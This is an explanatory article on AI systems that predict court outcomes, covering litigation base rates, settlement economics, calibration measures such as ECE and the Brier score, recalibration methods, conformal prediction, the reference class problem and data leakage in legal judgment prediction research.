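# Calibration and Accountability of AI Systems That Predict Court Outcomes

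## What these systems predict and who uses them

Court outcome prediction is the use of statistical models or language models to estimate how a legal dispute will end before a court has decided it. A predictor takes in some description of a case and puts out either an outcome or a probability. The usual figure is the win probability: the stated chance, from 0 to 100%, that the claimant wins. (The claimant is the party who sues, the "plaintiff" in American usage.)

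Lawyers predicted court outcomes long before they had software to do it. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law as a prediction of what courts will do, and a client deciding whether to accept a settlement offer wants a forecast, with or without a number. Software adds the number, which is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that claimants win about 70% of the cases given a 70% win probability.

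### The path of a civil lawsuit

A civil suit in a United States federal court begins when the claimant files a complaint describing the wrong and the remedy sought. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's guide, the defendant generally has 21 days to answer. The defendant may first ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing for instance that the court has no jurisdiction or that the complaint describes nothing the law would remedy. If the case survives, the two sides enter discovery, in which they hand over documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then move for summary judgment, asking the judge to rule without a trial because no real dispute of fact remains and the law clearly favours one party. Whatever is left goes to trial, where the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The parties can settle at any point, even while the jury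 is deliberating, and judges encourage them to, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*.

Federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and only 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. In 1990, the share was 4.3%.

It is tempting to conclude that everything else settled, and lawyers often repeat that 95% of civil cases do. This is folklore. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, traced the figure to studies that subtracted the number of trials from the number of filings and called the remainder "settlement". They trained a language model to label entries on docket sheets, the running logs that courts keep of each case, and ran it over 346,916 federal cases from 2016 and 2017. About 57% of the cases contained some resolution by the parties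 themselves, but only 30% carried an explicit sign of mutual agreement. In the others the claimant simply withdrew, and an outsider often cannot tell whether money changed hands first. For the 292,911 cases with a single recorded ending, the endings break down like this:

| Ending | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 29.5% | The docket shows mutual agreement |
| Voluntary dismissal only | 25.9% | The claimant withdrew, perhaps after a private deal |
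| Other dismissal | 22.7% | A dismissal that fits no other label |
| Transfer or remand | 8.5% | Another court took over |
| Dismissal on an early motion | 5.8% | The judge accepted an objection such as lack of jurisdiction |
| Summary judgment | 4.1% | The judge ruled without a trial |
| Default judgment | 2.6% | The defendant never responded |
| Administrative closing | 0.5% | The court took the case off its active list |
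| Trial | 0.4% | A judge or jury heard the evidence |

### What a predictor can forecast

Predicting who wins a case requires first deciding what counts as winning. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 American states. It counts a case as a loss for the claimant if the court ruled for the defendant or if a dismissal ended the case, even on purely procedural grounds. By this definition, claimants lost 44% of the cases, won 22% and settled 34%. Excluding settlements, as most earlier prediction research did, raises the claimants' win rate from 22% to about 33%. A win probability therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases were counted.

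Rulings on motions are a narrower target for prediction. The judge grants or denies the motion, wholly or in part, before the case ends. Lex Machina, which the legal publisher LexisNexis bought, sells estimates of how likely a given judge is to grant certain motions in certain kinds of case.

Sums of money are harder to predict because parties often keep the terms of a settlement, and sometimes its existence, out of the public record. Developers who work from court files can learn what juries and judges awarded, but much less about what defendants paid to settle.

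Lera and colleagues treat settlement as an outcome in its own right, with its own probability. They also make a new forecast at every filing, so a case with ten documents gets ten forecasts. Among cases of the same length, the average uncertainty of the forecasts did not change after the first filing, although the model had access to every new document.

### Base rates, training sets and test sets

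A base rate is the share of cases of a given type that end in a given way. Among federal cases with a single ending, Alexander and colleagues found that the parties resolved 75% to 80% of copyright and consumer-credit suits, but about 15% or fewer of prisoners' suits over their conditions. The type of suit alone therefore gives a fair forecast of whether it will end by agreement.

Any predictor has to beat that kind of guess. To find out whether it does, researchers train the model on one set of cases and their outcomes, then compare its forecasts for a separate test set with what happened. Lera and colleagues trained their model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%. This resembles real use, since a lawyer has only past cases to learn from when forecasting a future one. The model named the right outcome out of three in 61% of its forecasts. Always guessing settlement,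 the most common outcome in the test set, would have been right 45% of the time. The model therefore beat the base rate by 16 percentage points. A simpler version without the text of the filings or the histories of judges and law firms beat the base rate by 13 points.

### Three kinds of predictor

The oldest kind of system predicts outcomes from the features of a case. Somebody records each past case as a row of facts, such as the court, the area of law, whether the parties are people or companies, the amount claimed, and the track records of the judge and law firms. An algorithm then finds the combinations of facts that went with wins and losses. Lera and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees of yes-or-no questions built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Their model uses 98 features of each filing to estimate the probabilities of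 a win, a loss and a settlement, which add up to 100%. The most informative features recorded how often claimants had won the most similar earlier cases. The identities of the judge and law firms added little once the model had the other features.

A text classifier learns from the words instead. Software turns each document into a long list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and training adjusts the classifier until the correct label tends to score highest. Computer scientists call the task legal judgment prediction. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 31 datasets in six languages, with widely varying outputs. For Chinese criminal cases, the classifier may predict the applicable article of law, the charge and the prison term. For a civil claim, it predicts whether the judge will reject, partly support or support the claim.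 The input is usually a description of the facts, often the judge's own summary, which no litigant has when deciding whether to sue or settle.

Users can also ask language models, the systems behind chatbots, for predictions. They describe the dispute or upload the papers, ask for the chance of winning, and get a reply with a figure in it, often with reasons. They can then add a fact and ask again. This is by far the most flexible arrangement, since it needs no table of features and no collection of past cases. Feature models and text classifiers get their probabilities from fitting to the outcomes of many past cases, but a language model generates its figure as text, without any fitting to court outcomes unless a developer has added that step.

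In practice, developers combine the methods. Lera and colleagues used a language model to read every filing, answer a fixed list of questions about it and write a short summary, and used decision trees to make the forecasts.

### Early history

The results in this paragraph are historical and do not measure what present systems can do. In the 1950s, as Cui and colleagues recount, researchers ran regressions on 26 factual elements of US Supreme Court cases about the right to counsel, with 14 cases to learn from and 14 to test on. In 1963 the American lawyer Reed Lawlor speculated that computers would one day analyse and predict judicial decisions. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn, Ruger and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model with 83 legal experts on the Supreme Court's 2002 term. The model used six crude features of each case and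 628 earlier decisions by the same justices. For Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, it first checked whether the lower court's ruling was liberal and, if so, predicted a vote to reverse. That prediction was wrong for the University of Michigan law school's affirmative action case and right for the undergraduate one. Over 68 cases the model got 75.0% of outcomes right and the experts 59.1%, although the experts were slightly better on individual justices' votes and the team warned that another term might go differently. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used text instead of features and reached 79% accuracy on whether that court had found a violation. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) used features again, covered 1816 to 2015, and retrained its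 model for each term on earlier terms only. The model got 70.2% of some 28,000 outcomes right, roughly ten points better than always guessing "affirm", since the Court affirmed in about 60% of those cases.

### Who uses the number

Law firms use forecasts to decide whether to take a case, and later to advise clients on a motion or a settlement offer. The first use matters most to firms that work for a contingency fee, because they receive a share of the winnings if the client wins and nothing if the client loses. Alexander surveyed the products on sale around 2022 in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*. She considered LexisNexis's own analytics more descriptive than predictive, because they showed facts such as how many cases a judge had handled in an area of law and left any prediction to the lawyer. Even simple counts could differ between products.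 Different research products gave counts from nine to thirty-two for the summary-judgment opinions one Texas judge had issued in patent cases. Some large firms built their own tools. Outsiders could rarely check how accurate any of these systems were, because access cost money and the companies kept their algorithms secret.

PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) reports a claim by Ashley Fetyko, a lawyer who defends insurers, that claimants' firms now use AI to flag the cases most likely to end in a "nuclear verdict" and concentrate their resources on them. A nuclear verdict is an exceptionally large jury award. Fetyko is describing her opponents, so her account is weak evidence of how common the practice is, but the practice fits the incentives of a contingency fee. It also shows that a firm may care less about its chance of winning than about the size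 of a rare, very large award.

Insurers pay many of the claims that those firms bring. For each claim, the insurer has to set a reserve, the money it puts aside to cover the likely cost, and then choose between paying and defending. A litigation funder, a company that pays for someone else's lawsuit in return for part of the proceeds, decides whether to back the claim and at what price. Both handle many cases at once, so they can tolerate being wrong about any single one as long as the errors average out.

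A person without a lawyer has one case and must decide whether to sue, whether to fight a claim, and whether an offer is good. Alexander cites a 2017 study by the largest American funder of civil legal aid, in which low-income households got inadequate or no legal help with 86% of their civil legal problems. She looked for predictors made for these people and found almost none, since there is little money in eviction defence or benefits appeals. The closest tools were form-fillers and rule-based questionnaires.

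Chatbots have since made forecasts available to anyone, but laypeople describe their cases badly. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of language models that advise laypeople on Chinese civil disputes, notes that judgment-prediction methods generally assume a professionally written case description. If a tenant leaves out the date of a notice because she doesn't know it matters, the forecast won't take it into account.

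### The settlement range

All these users eventually compare the forecast with an offer, and the standard economic model of settlement describes how. In the model, the court will award a sum J if the claimant wins. The claimant estimates the probability of winning as p and expects to spend c on taking the case to judgment. Going to judgment is then worth pJ − c to the claimant on average, which is the least the claimant should accept. The defendant separately estimates the probability that the claimant wins as d and expects to spend c'. Going to judgment then costs the defendant dJ + c' on average, which is the most the defendant should pay. The settlement range is the set of sums between these two limits.

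Suppose J is $100,000, each side would spend $20,000 on litigation, and both put the claimant's chance of winning at 60%. The claimant's minimum is $60,000 minus $20,000, or $40,000. The defendant's maximum is $60,000 plus $20,000, or $80,000. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off, on average, than a judgment would, but the model doesn't predict where in that range they will settle. The range is $40,000 wide, which is the combined amount they save by not litigating.

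The model assumes that each side pays its own costs, that both expect the same award, and that both are risk-neutral. The last assumption is unlikely to hold for someone with a single case and rent to pay. The model also counts only future costs, so the settlement range narrows as the parties spend money on discovery and have less left to save by settling.

A range exists as long as (p − d)J is no greater than c + c', so the two sides can disagree and still settle. In the example, no sum could satisfy both if the claimant's estimate exceeded the defendant's by more than 40 percentage points. An error in either estimate shifts that side's limit, whether the estimate came from a lawyer or a machine. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein built their 1984 theory of litigation on this condition. In their theory, disputes go to trial when the two sides' estimates differ by more than settling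 would save. As Lera and colleagues summarise it, that happens most often in cases close to the legal line, where either result is plausible. The cases that courts decide are therefore an unusual sample of all disputes, and predictors learn from the judgments in those cases.

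## What calibration means and how it is measured

Settlement calculations use the predicted win probability directly. Suppose a predictor gives a claimant an 80% chance of winning when claimants in her position win 65% of the time. With $100,000 at stake and $20,000 in costs, she will hold out for $60,000 when she ought to take anything above $45,000. Even if the predictor is good at telling strong cases from weak ones, she can lose money by relying on its probability.

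### The definition

A formula makes the idea of calibration exact. Let Y be 1 if the claimant wins and 0 if not, and let f(X) be the probability that the predictor gives to a case with description X. Calibration then means

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

The left side is the average outcome among cases that received the same probability, which is simply the share that claimants won.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate why calibration is useful with the decision to carry an umbrella. If you assign a loss of 0.1 to carrying one on a dry day and 0.9 to getting caught in the rain without one, you should carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. As long as the forecasts are calibrated, that rule is the best way to use them, even if the forecaster is mediocre. Similarly, a client with a rule for accepting or rejecting settlement offers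 can apply it directly to a calibrated predictor's number, even if the predictor isn't the best possible one.

### Accuracy, discrimination and confident prose

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the predictor names the right outcome. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. A predictor that reports 99% confidence in every winner it picks and is right 90% of the time is very accurate but badly calibrated.

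Discrimination is how well a system ranks cases by their likelihood of winning. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen winning case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen losing one, with ties counting half. Halving every probability leaves the AUROC unchanged because the cases stay in the same order, but a case that deserved 80% now gets 40%. A law firm choosing which ten of a hundred enquiries to take on may need only discrimination, but anyone who multiplies the probability by a sum of money also needs calibration.

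Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities that a language model assigns internally to the words it produces, the figure it writes when a user asks how sure it is, and the hedging or assurance in its wording. One of these can be well calibrated while another is not, and the user usually sees only the text. A reply that calls a claim "very strong" cannot be checked against a frequency until somebody turns the phrase into a number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

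### One hundred cases

Take an invented predictor and 100 lawsuits that ended in a win or a loss.

| Win probability given | Cases | Claimants won | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 20% |

A reliability diagram plots the share of cases won against the predicted probability of winning. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. Here two points lie on the diagonal, and the point for the 80% group lies 15 percentage points below it.

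Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. For each group k, take the gap between the probability given, p_k, and the share won, w_k. Ignore its sign, weight it by the group's share of the cases, and add up:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |w_k − p_k|

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.06. The average gap is six percentage points, but forty clients were given probabilities 15 points too high and the other sixty were given accurate ones.

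ECE ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it cannot show whether the probabilities are too high or too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. The eleven models tested, released in 2024 and 2025, reported 88% confidence on average over several sets of general questions and answered 79% correctly.

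Confidence of that kind differs from a win probability, because a 20% chance that the claimant wins counts as 80% confidence that the claimant loses. Scoring by confidence therefore merges the 80% and 20% groups into one group of 70 cases, in which the predictor picked the right winner 50 times, or 71%. The predictor's forecasts of defeat were exactly right, and all of the error was in the forecasts for claimants given an 80% chance of winning. A study that reports only confidence calibration would miss this and make the predictor look mildly overconfident in both groups.

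### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A case with an 80% forecast adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the sum if the claimant wins and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the claimant loses. The sum over all 100 cases is 22.3, so the score, which is the average, is 0.223. A lower score is better.

The Brier score is "strictly proper", meaning a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score only by giving the probability she believes. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100% to impress the client, and 0.25 if she hedges at 50%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not strictly proper.

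In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets them out as reliability − resolution + uncertainty. With b for the base rate, which is 47% in the example:

- Reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (p_k − w_k)². This is the penalty for miscalibration: 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.009.
- Resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (w_k − b)². This is the reward for sorting cases into groups that really do end differently: 0.4 × 0.18² + 0.3 × 0.03² + 0.3 × 0.27² = 0.0351.
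- Uncertainty = b × (1 − b). This is the score of someone who gives every claimant the base rate: 0.47 × 0.53 = 0.2491.

And 0.009 − 0.0351 + 0.2491 = 0.223, as before.

The uncertainty term does not depend on the predictor, so comparing raw Brier scores across different kinds of case is misleading. If prisoners win 5% of some type of suit, predicting a 5% chance of winning in every suit scores 0.0475, which looks much better than 0.223 but takes no skill. The Brier skill score corrects for this by measuring the improvement over the base rate. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) gives this score as one minus the ratio of the Brier score to the uncertainty term. Here that is 1 − 0.223 / 0.2491, or about 0.10, so the predictor removes about a tenth of the squared error that predicting the base rate would leave.

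Skill is negative when a forecaster scores worse than one who always gives the base rate. Siegert gives an example in which events fall into six equally common groups, with true chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%. The forecaster gets the first five groups right but gives the sixth 100% instead of 55%. The reliability penalty for that one exaggeration (0.034) is larger than the resolution gained by sorting all the groups correctly (0.029), so always giving the base rate of 30% would have scored better. A vendor's system that assessed most cases well could fail in the same way if it were too confident about the strongest ones.

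### The trouble with bins

The example is easy to check because it has only three forecast values. Most statistical predictors give values like 63.7%, which hardly any two cases share. The usual solution is to group forecasts into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the percentage of its cases that were won.

Measured calibration depends on where the bin edges fall. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and the diagrams differed drastically with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Language models have a different problem because the confidence figures they write cluster on a few round values. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the confidence that GPT-5.2 reported on a general-knowledge test was mostly values such as 90, 95 and 100, and its expected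 calibration error (ECE) differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 bins and 20.

Wide bins can also hide errors completely. Suppose half the cases in a bin had a forecast of 62% and claimants won 78% of them, while the other half had a forecast of 78% and claimants won 62%. The average forecast and the share won are both 70%, so the binned ECE is zero, even though every forecast in the bin was 16 points off.

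Narrow bins hold few cases, so the share won in each will differ from the forecast by chance. ECE counts every gap as positive, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated predictor that gave the same hundred forecasts as in the example would have an average ECE of about 0.06 from chance alone, about the same as in the example. The shortfall in the 80% group is somewhat better evidence of miscalibration, since 26 or fewer wins in 40 cases would happen only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 80%. Even so, a bias correction that Siegert describes shrinks the reliability term from 0.009 to about 0.002. An ECE from a hundred cases is very weak evidence about calibration, and a vendor who quotes one should also give the number of cases and bins.

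More data does not entirely solve this problem. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that no method can estimate the true ECE reliably without some assumption about how smoothly the win rate changes with the forecast. Their own measure uses no bins. It sorts the cases by forecast, multiplies the errors (outcome minus forecast) of each pair of neighbours, and averages the products. If the predictor is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel out on average. If forecasts in some region are too high, errors there are negative on average, so the products of neighbouring errors are positive on average. The measure does not overstate miscalibration on average, because its average never exceeds the squared version of the true ECE, but it can miss some miscalibration if the win rate changes erratically with the forecast.

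### Recalibration

A predictor with good discrimination but bad calibration is worth repairing. Recalibration uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate how the predictor's probabilities relate to actual win rates. It then adjusts later forecasts to match, without changing the predictor itself. Three methods are common, and each uses the past cases differently.

Temperature scaling turns each probability into a raw score, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. It divides every score by one number T, the temperature, and converts the results back to probabilities. If T is greater than 1, forecasts move towards 50%. The method uses the value of T that makes the known outcomes most probable, about 1.5 here.

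Platt scaling also multiplies the scores by a fitted number, but it then adds a constant, so it can shift all forecasts up or down.

Isotonic regression finds the step function that best matches the outcomes without reversing the order of any two forecasts. It doesn't assume a particular formula for the relationship between forecasts and outcomes. The algorithm goes through the cases in order of forecast, and whenever a group has a lower win rate than the group below it, it pools the two and assigns both their combined win rate.

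| Original forecast | Share won | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 71% | 67% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 29% | 23% | 20% |

Temperature scaling lowers ECE only from 0.06 to 0.05. The predictor was too optimistic about claimants at the high end of its forecasts but accurate at the low end. Temperature scaling adjusts every forecast with the same parameter, so correcting the high forecasts distorts the low ones. Isotonic regression matches the table perfectly, but this is expected on the cases it was fitted to, and it will also have fitted chance patterns in them. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) adds that isotonic regression works well only where the win rate rises with the forecast.

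Even perfect recalibration removes only the reliability term, which lowers the Brier score from 0.223 to 0.214. Cases that shared a forecast still share one, so recalibration cannot separate the 26 winners in the top group from the 14 losers. Resolution therefore stays at 0.0351 and the AUROC at 0.70.

### Declining to answer

A predictor can also use selective prediction, answering only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise leaving the case to a person. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to European Court of Human Rights cases and describes the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases that get an answer, and risk, the error rate among those cases. If the example predictor had to name a winner in all 100 cases, it would be wrong in 35. If it declined the 30 cases in which its confidence was 50%, coverage would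 fall to 70% and risk to 20 in 70, or 29%.

Selective prediction needs a good ranking of cases by confidence, but it doesn't need calibration, since a badly miscalibrated predictor can still identify which of its answers are least likely to be right. Setting the threshold in advance ("answer only if you are 90% likely to be right") does rely on calibration.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability, with a guarantee about how often the set will contain the true one. The method scores each past case by how surprising its outcome was, for example as one minus the probability the predictor gave that outcome. It then sets a cut-off that covers the desired share of those scores, with a slight upward correction for the limited number of cases. The set for a new case includes every outcome that is no more surprising than the cut-off.

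With a target of 75%, this method gives a cut-off of 0.5 on the hundred cases. A claimant with an 80% forecast gets the set "win", one with 20% gets "lose", and one with 50% gets "win or lose". The sets contain the true outcome in 80 of the 100 cases, which meets the target.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds on average over all cases, however flawed the predictor, provided that new cases come from the same mixture as the old ones. It does not hold for each kind of client. Claimants who got the set "win" won only 65% of the time, and the thirty "win or lose" sets, which couldn't be wrong, made up the difference. Raising the target to 90% turns every set into "win or lose", which meets the target but is useless to clients. If the law changes, or a different sort of claimant starts to sue, the old cases no longer resemble the new ones and the guarantee no longer applies. Conformal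 prediction is therefore good at showing how uncertain a predictor is, but it doesn't give the probability that a client needs when choosing between an offer and a trial.

### Calibrated and useless

The simplest calibrated predictor gives every claimant the base rate. In the example, it would give all 100 claimants a 47% chance of winning, and 47 would win. Its ECE is zero, which is better than the 0.06 of the predictor that sorts cases into three groups. But its resolution and skill are also zero and its AUROC is 0.5, so a claimant cannot use it to learn how her chances differ from anyone else's.

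Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, makes the same point with the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. Another has a crystal ball and gives 100% or 0%, always correctly. Both are calibrated in the ordinary sense. Dawid distinguishes them by also requiring calibration on subsets of days. It always rains on the odd days, so the first forecaster's 50% is too low for that subset. In litigation, the corresponding test would be to check the forecasts separately for each court, type of claim or kind of party, which a later section discusses.

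Forecasting the base rate for every case may still be useful to an insurer. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration shows how many events will happen but not which ones, and that this is enough for someone who cares equally about each. That condition fails when claims differ in size. An insurer might face 50 claims of $10,000 and 50 of $1 million, each given a 50% chance of success. If claimants win 30% of the small claims and 70% of the large ones, 50 win in total and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the insurer pays about $35 million instead of the expected $25 million. In Höltgen's view, forecasts must be calibrated within each group of cases with the same stakes for expected values based on them to match the actual results.

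### Two calibrated answers for one client

Two calibrated predictors can give the same person different chances of winning. Suppose one predictor uses whether a claimant had a written contract and another uses whether she complained in time. Of 100 past claimants with a contract, 90 won. Of 100 past claimants who complained late, 50 won. Each predictor reports the rate for its group, so both are calibrated. If a new client has a contract but complained late, the first predictor gives her a 90% chance and the second gives her 50%.

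Two systems can give different probabilities for the same event without either malfunctioning. Gopalan and Hu give the example of two weather forecasters who predict 60% and 30% for the same day because each averages over a different set of days. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, describes this as a well-documented problem in medicine, where valid methods can give one patient very different risks.

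The data may contain a better answer. Suppose 20 of the past claimants had a contract and also complained late. The two published rates imply only that at least ten of those 20 won, so her chance could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Narrowing that range requires checking how many of them won. If 14 did, the best available figure is 70%, and both predictors' estimates were wrong for people like her.

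*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) turns this into a general procedure. The procedure collects the cases on which two predictors disagree substantially and splits them by which predictor gives the higher figure. In the group with the larger disagreement, it compares each predictor's average forecast with what happened. Because the two averages differ, the outcomes must contradict at least one of them. The procedure corrects that predictor on that group, which provably lowers its squared error, and then repeats. Since the error can't fall forever, the process ends quickly, with two predictors that agree on almost every case.

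That is a strong result, but the agreed forecasts can still be wrong, and a few cases stay in dispute. Roth and colleagues suggest spending more human effort on the disputed cases or giving the person concerned the benefit of the doubt. The procedure is also hard to apply in law because it needs both predictors' forecasts for the same cases, and vendors who keep their systems secret have little reason to supply them. Today, a client with two conflicting forecasts mostly has to ask each source which cases it was averaging over.

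### What 70% means for one client

A lawsuit happens only once, so if a client is told they have a 70% chance of winning, neither a win nor a loss shows whether that estimate was right. This raises the question of what the 70% refers to.

If a 70% forecast means that claimants win 70% of cases like hers, it depends on which cases count as like hers. She belongs to many groups at once, each with its own win rate: people suing landlords, people suing in that court, people with a signed lease and no lawyer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated it with a man named John Smith, aged 50, and the chance that he would die at 61. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that some version of the problem arises under every interpretation of probability, including those that treat probability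 as a degree of belief.

Dawid sees little reason to think that the rate would settle down to some "deep" risk as we match people on more and more facts, and no good way to check. Each added fact leaves fewer matching people, until only the person herself is left. Likewise, if we match lawsuits on the court, the judge, the claim, the sum and the wording of the lease, we soon have no past cases left.

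Dawid then starts instead from individual probabilities. Forecasters may give each individual any probability they like, but their forecasts must be calibrated on every subset of cases that anyone could pick out using the information the forecasters had. He shows that, in a long enough series, any two forecasters who have the same information and pass this test will give practically the same probabilities. So something close to a correct probability exists, but only relative to a body of information, and it may be impossible to compute.

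The client's 70% therefore describes what tends to happen to people who resemble her on the facts the predictor has. If her lawyer knows that the key witness has moved abroad and the predictor lacks that information, the lawyer is right to depart from 70%, even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated. So it makes sense to ask which facts went into the figure.

A group frequency is harder to justify as a guide for someone who will sue only once than for the insurer on the other side, which can average its results over many cases. She can still reasonably prefer a 70% chance of winning to a 40% chance, and nobody has offered her a better basis for deciding, but the argument from long-run success is weaker for her.

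### When judges disagree

Measures of calibration compare forecasts with what happened, as if each case had one right answer. Some researchers think this is misleading when competent people disagree about the answer, as judges often do.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, used pairs of sentences for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence followed from the other. They considered an ideal predictor that gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it, so an answer chosen by 60 people gets 60%. Calibration is usually measured by treating the majority's answer as correct. The ideal predictor always ranks that answer first, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier.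 To score well, it would have to predict more agreement than there was among the labellers.

When annotators disagree, recalibrating a model on majority labels can worsen its calibration against their actual choices. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial data set in which 70% of annotators would choose one label for one cluster of points and 30% another. Temperature scaling on majority labels cut the expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised it against the annotators' actual choices from 6.3% to 9.6%.

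In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected judges' votes at the European Court of Human Rights, where seven judges usually sit on a contested case, and trained a text classifier on the outcomes. Temperature scaling reduced the classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) from about 24% to 3%, but increased its average distance from the judges' votes from 26% to 37%.

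This last result is less damning than it looks. Scaling reduced the distance on split votes but increased it on unanimous ones, which were 93% of the test, because it pushed the forecasts towards the middle while the judges were all on one side. But a classifier that often can't tell which side a unanimous bench will take should give a middling probability, since this reflects the uncertainty in its prediction rather than disagreement among the judges.

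How much the objection matters depends on what the client wants to know. If she wants to know who will win, the forecast should be compared with the ruling, even when the judges split four to three. Disagreement between judges is also not a problem when one judge, drawn at random, decides each case. If 60% of a court's judges would find for her, then 60% of such cases end in a win, and ordinary calibration measures the right thing. Tao and colleagues found a similar result in their experiments, where one randomly chosen annotator's label per example worked as well for recalibration as the full distribution of labels. The problem arises when calibration is measured against a majority vote and the forecast is then read as a measure of how divided the judges are.

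A win probability alone can't tell a client whether judges would split on her case, which she may well want to know, for instance to guess whether an appeal is worthwhile. A forecast of 60% may mean that judges would split on the facts as they stand, or that the predictor has too few facts. If the predictor lacks facts, she might do well to wait for discovery before she settles, but if judges would split, waiting will cost money and leave the forecast about the same.

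## Forecasting a decision versus recognising one already made

A calibration test only makes sense if the predictor made its forecasts without access to the outcomes. Most published research on predicting court decisions does not meet this condition. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers from the previous ten years that claimed to predict decisions, and found only 12 (about 7%) that used suitable data. Those 12 reported scores between 56% and 79%. Many of the others reported over 90%, and one paper on French courts reported 99%.

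The difference comes largely from leakage, meaning information in a test that would not have existed when a real forecast was needed. In legal research, this information usually comes from the judgment itself.

### Three tasks under one name

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) divides "prediction" into three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment, which a keyword search can often do without machine learning. Outcome-based judgement categorisation means using a classifier to sort judgments by outcome based on part of their text, usually the section on the facts. Outcome forecasting means predicting a decision using only what was available before the court made it.

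Some of the papers that reported high scores were doing the first task without saying so. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) criticises researchers who "predict" a verdict from text that contains it. Categorisation is harder to fault. It resembles forecasting, and many researchers use it as a substitute because courts publish judgments but rarely the parties' filings.

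The facts in a judgment differ from the facts the parties started with. As Medvedeva and McBride explain, the parties usually dispute what happened, witnesses change their accounts, and the judge decides which version to accept. The judge then writes down the facts that matter under the legal rules she has applied. Suppose an employee claims he lost his job for reporting fraud, and the employer replies that he was always late. A judgment for the employer will probably list the late arrivals with their dates, while a judgment for the employee may barely mention them. A classifier that associates such lists with the employee losing has learned something about how judges justify decisions, which doesn't help an employee who hasn't yet had a hearing.

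Models that use features instead of text can have the same problem. Medvedeva and McBride mention a model of construction disputes that used the value of the claim. That value is a fair input if it was the sum the claimant asked for, but it is leakage if it was established during the proceedings. They also describe a public website that predicts Italian and Bulgarian VAT cases from claims that users type in, although its developers never trained or tested it on such claims.

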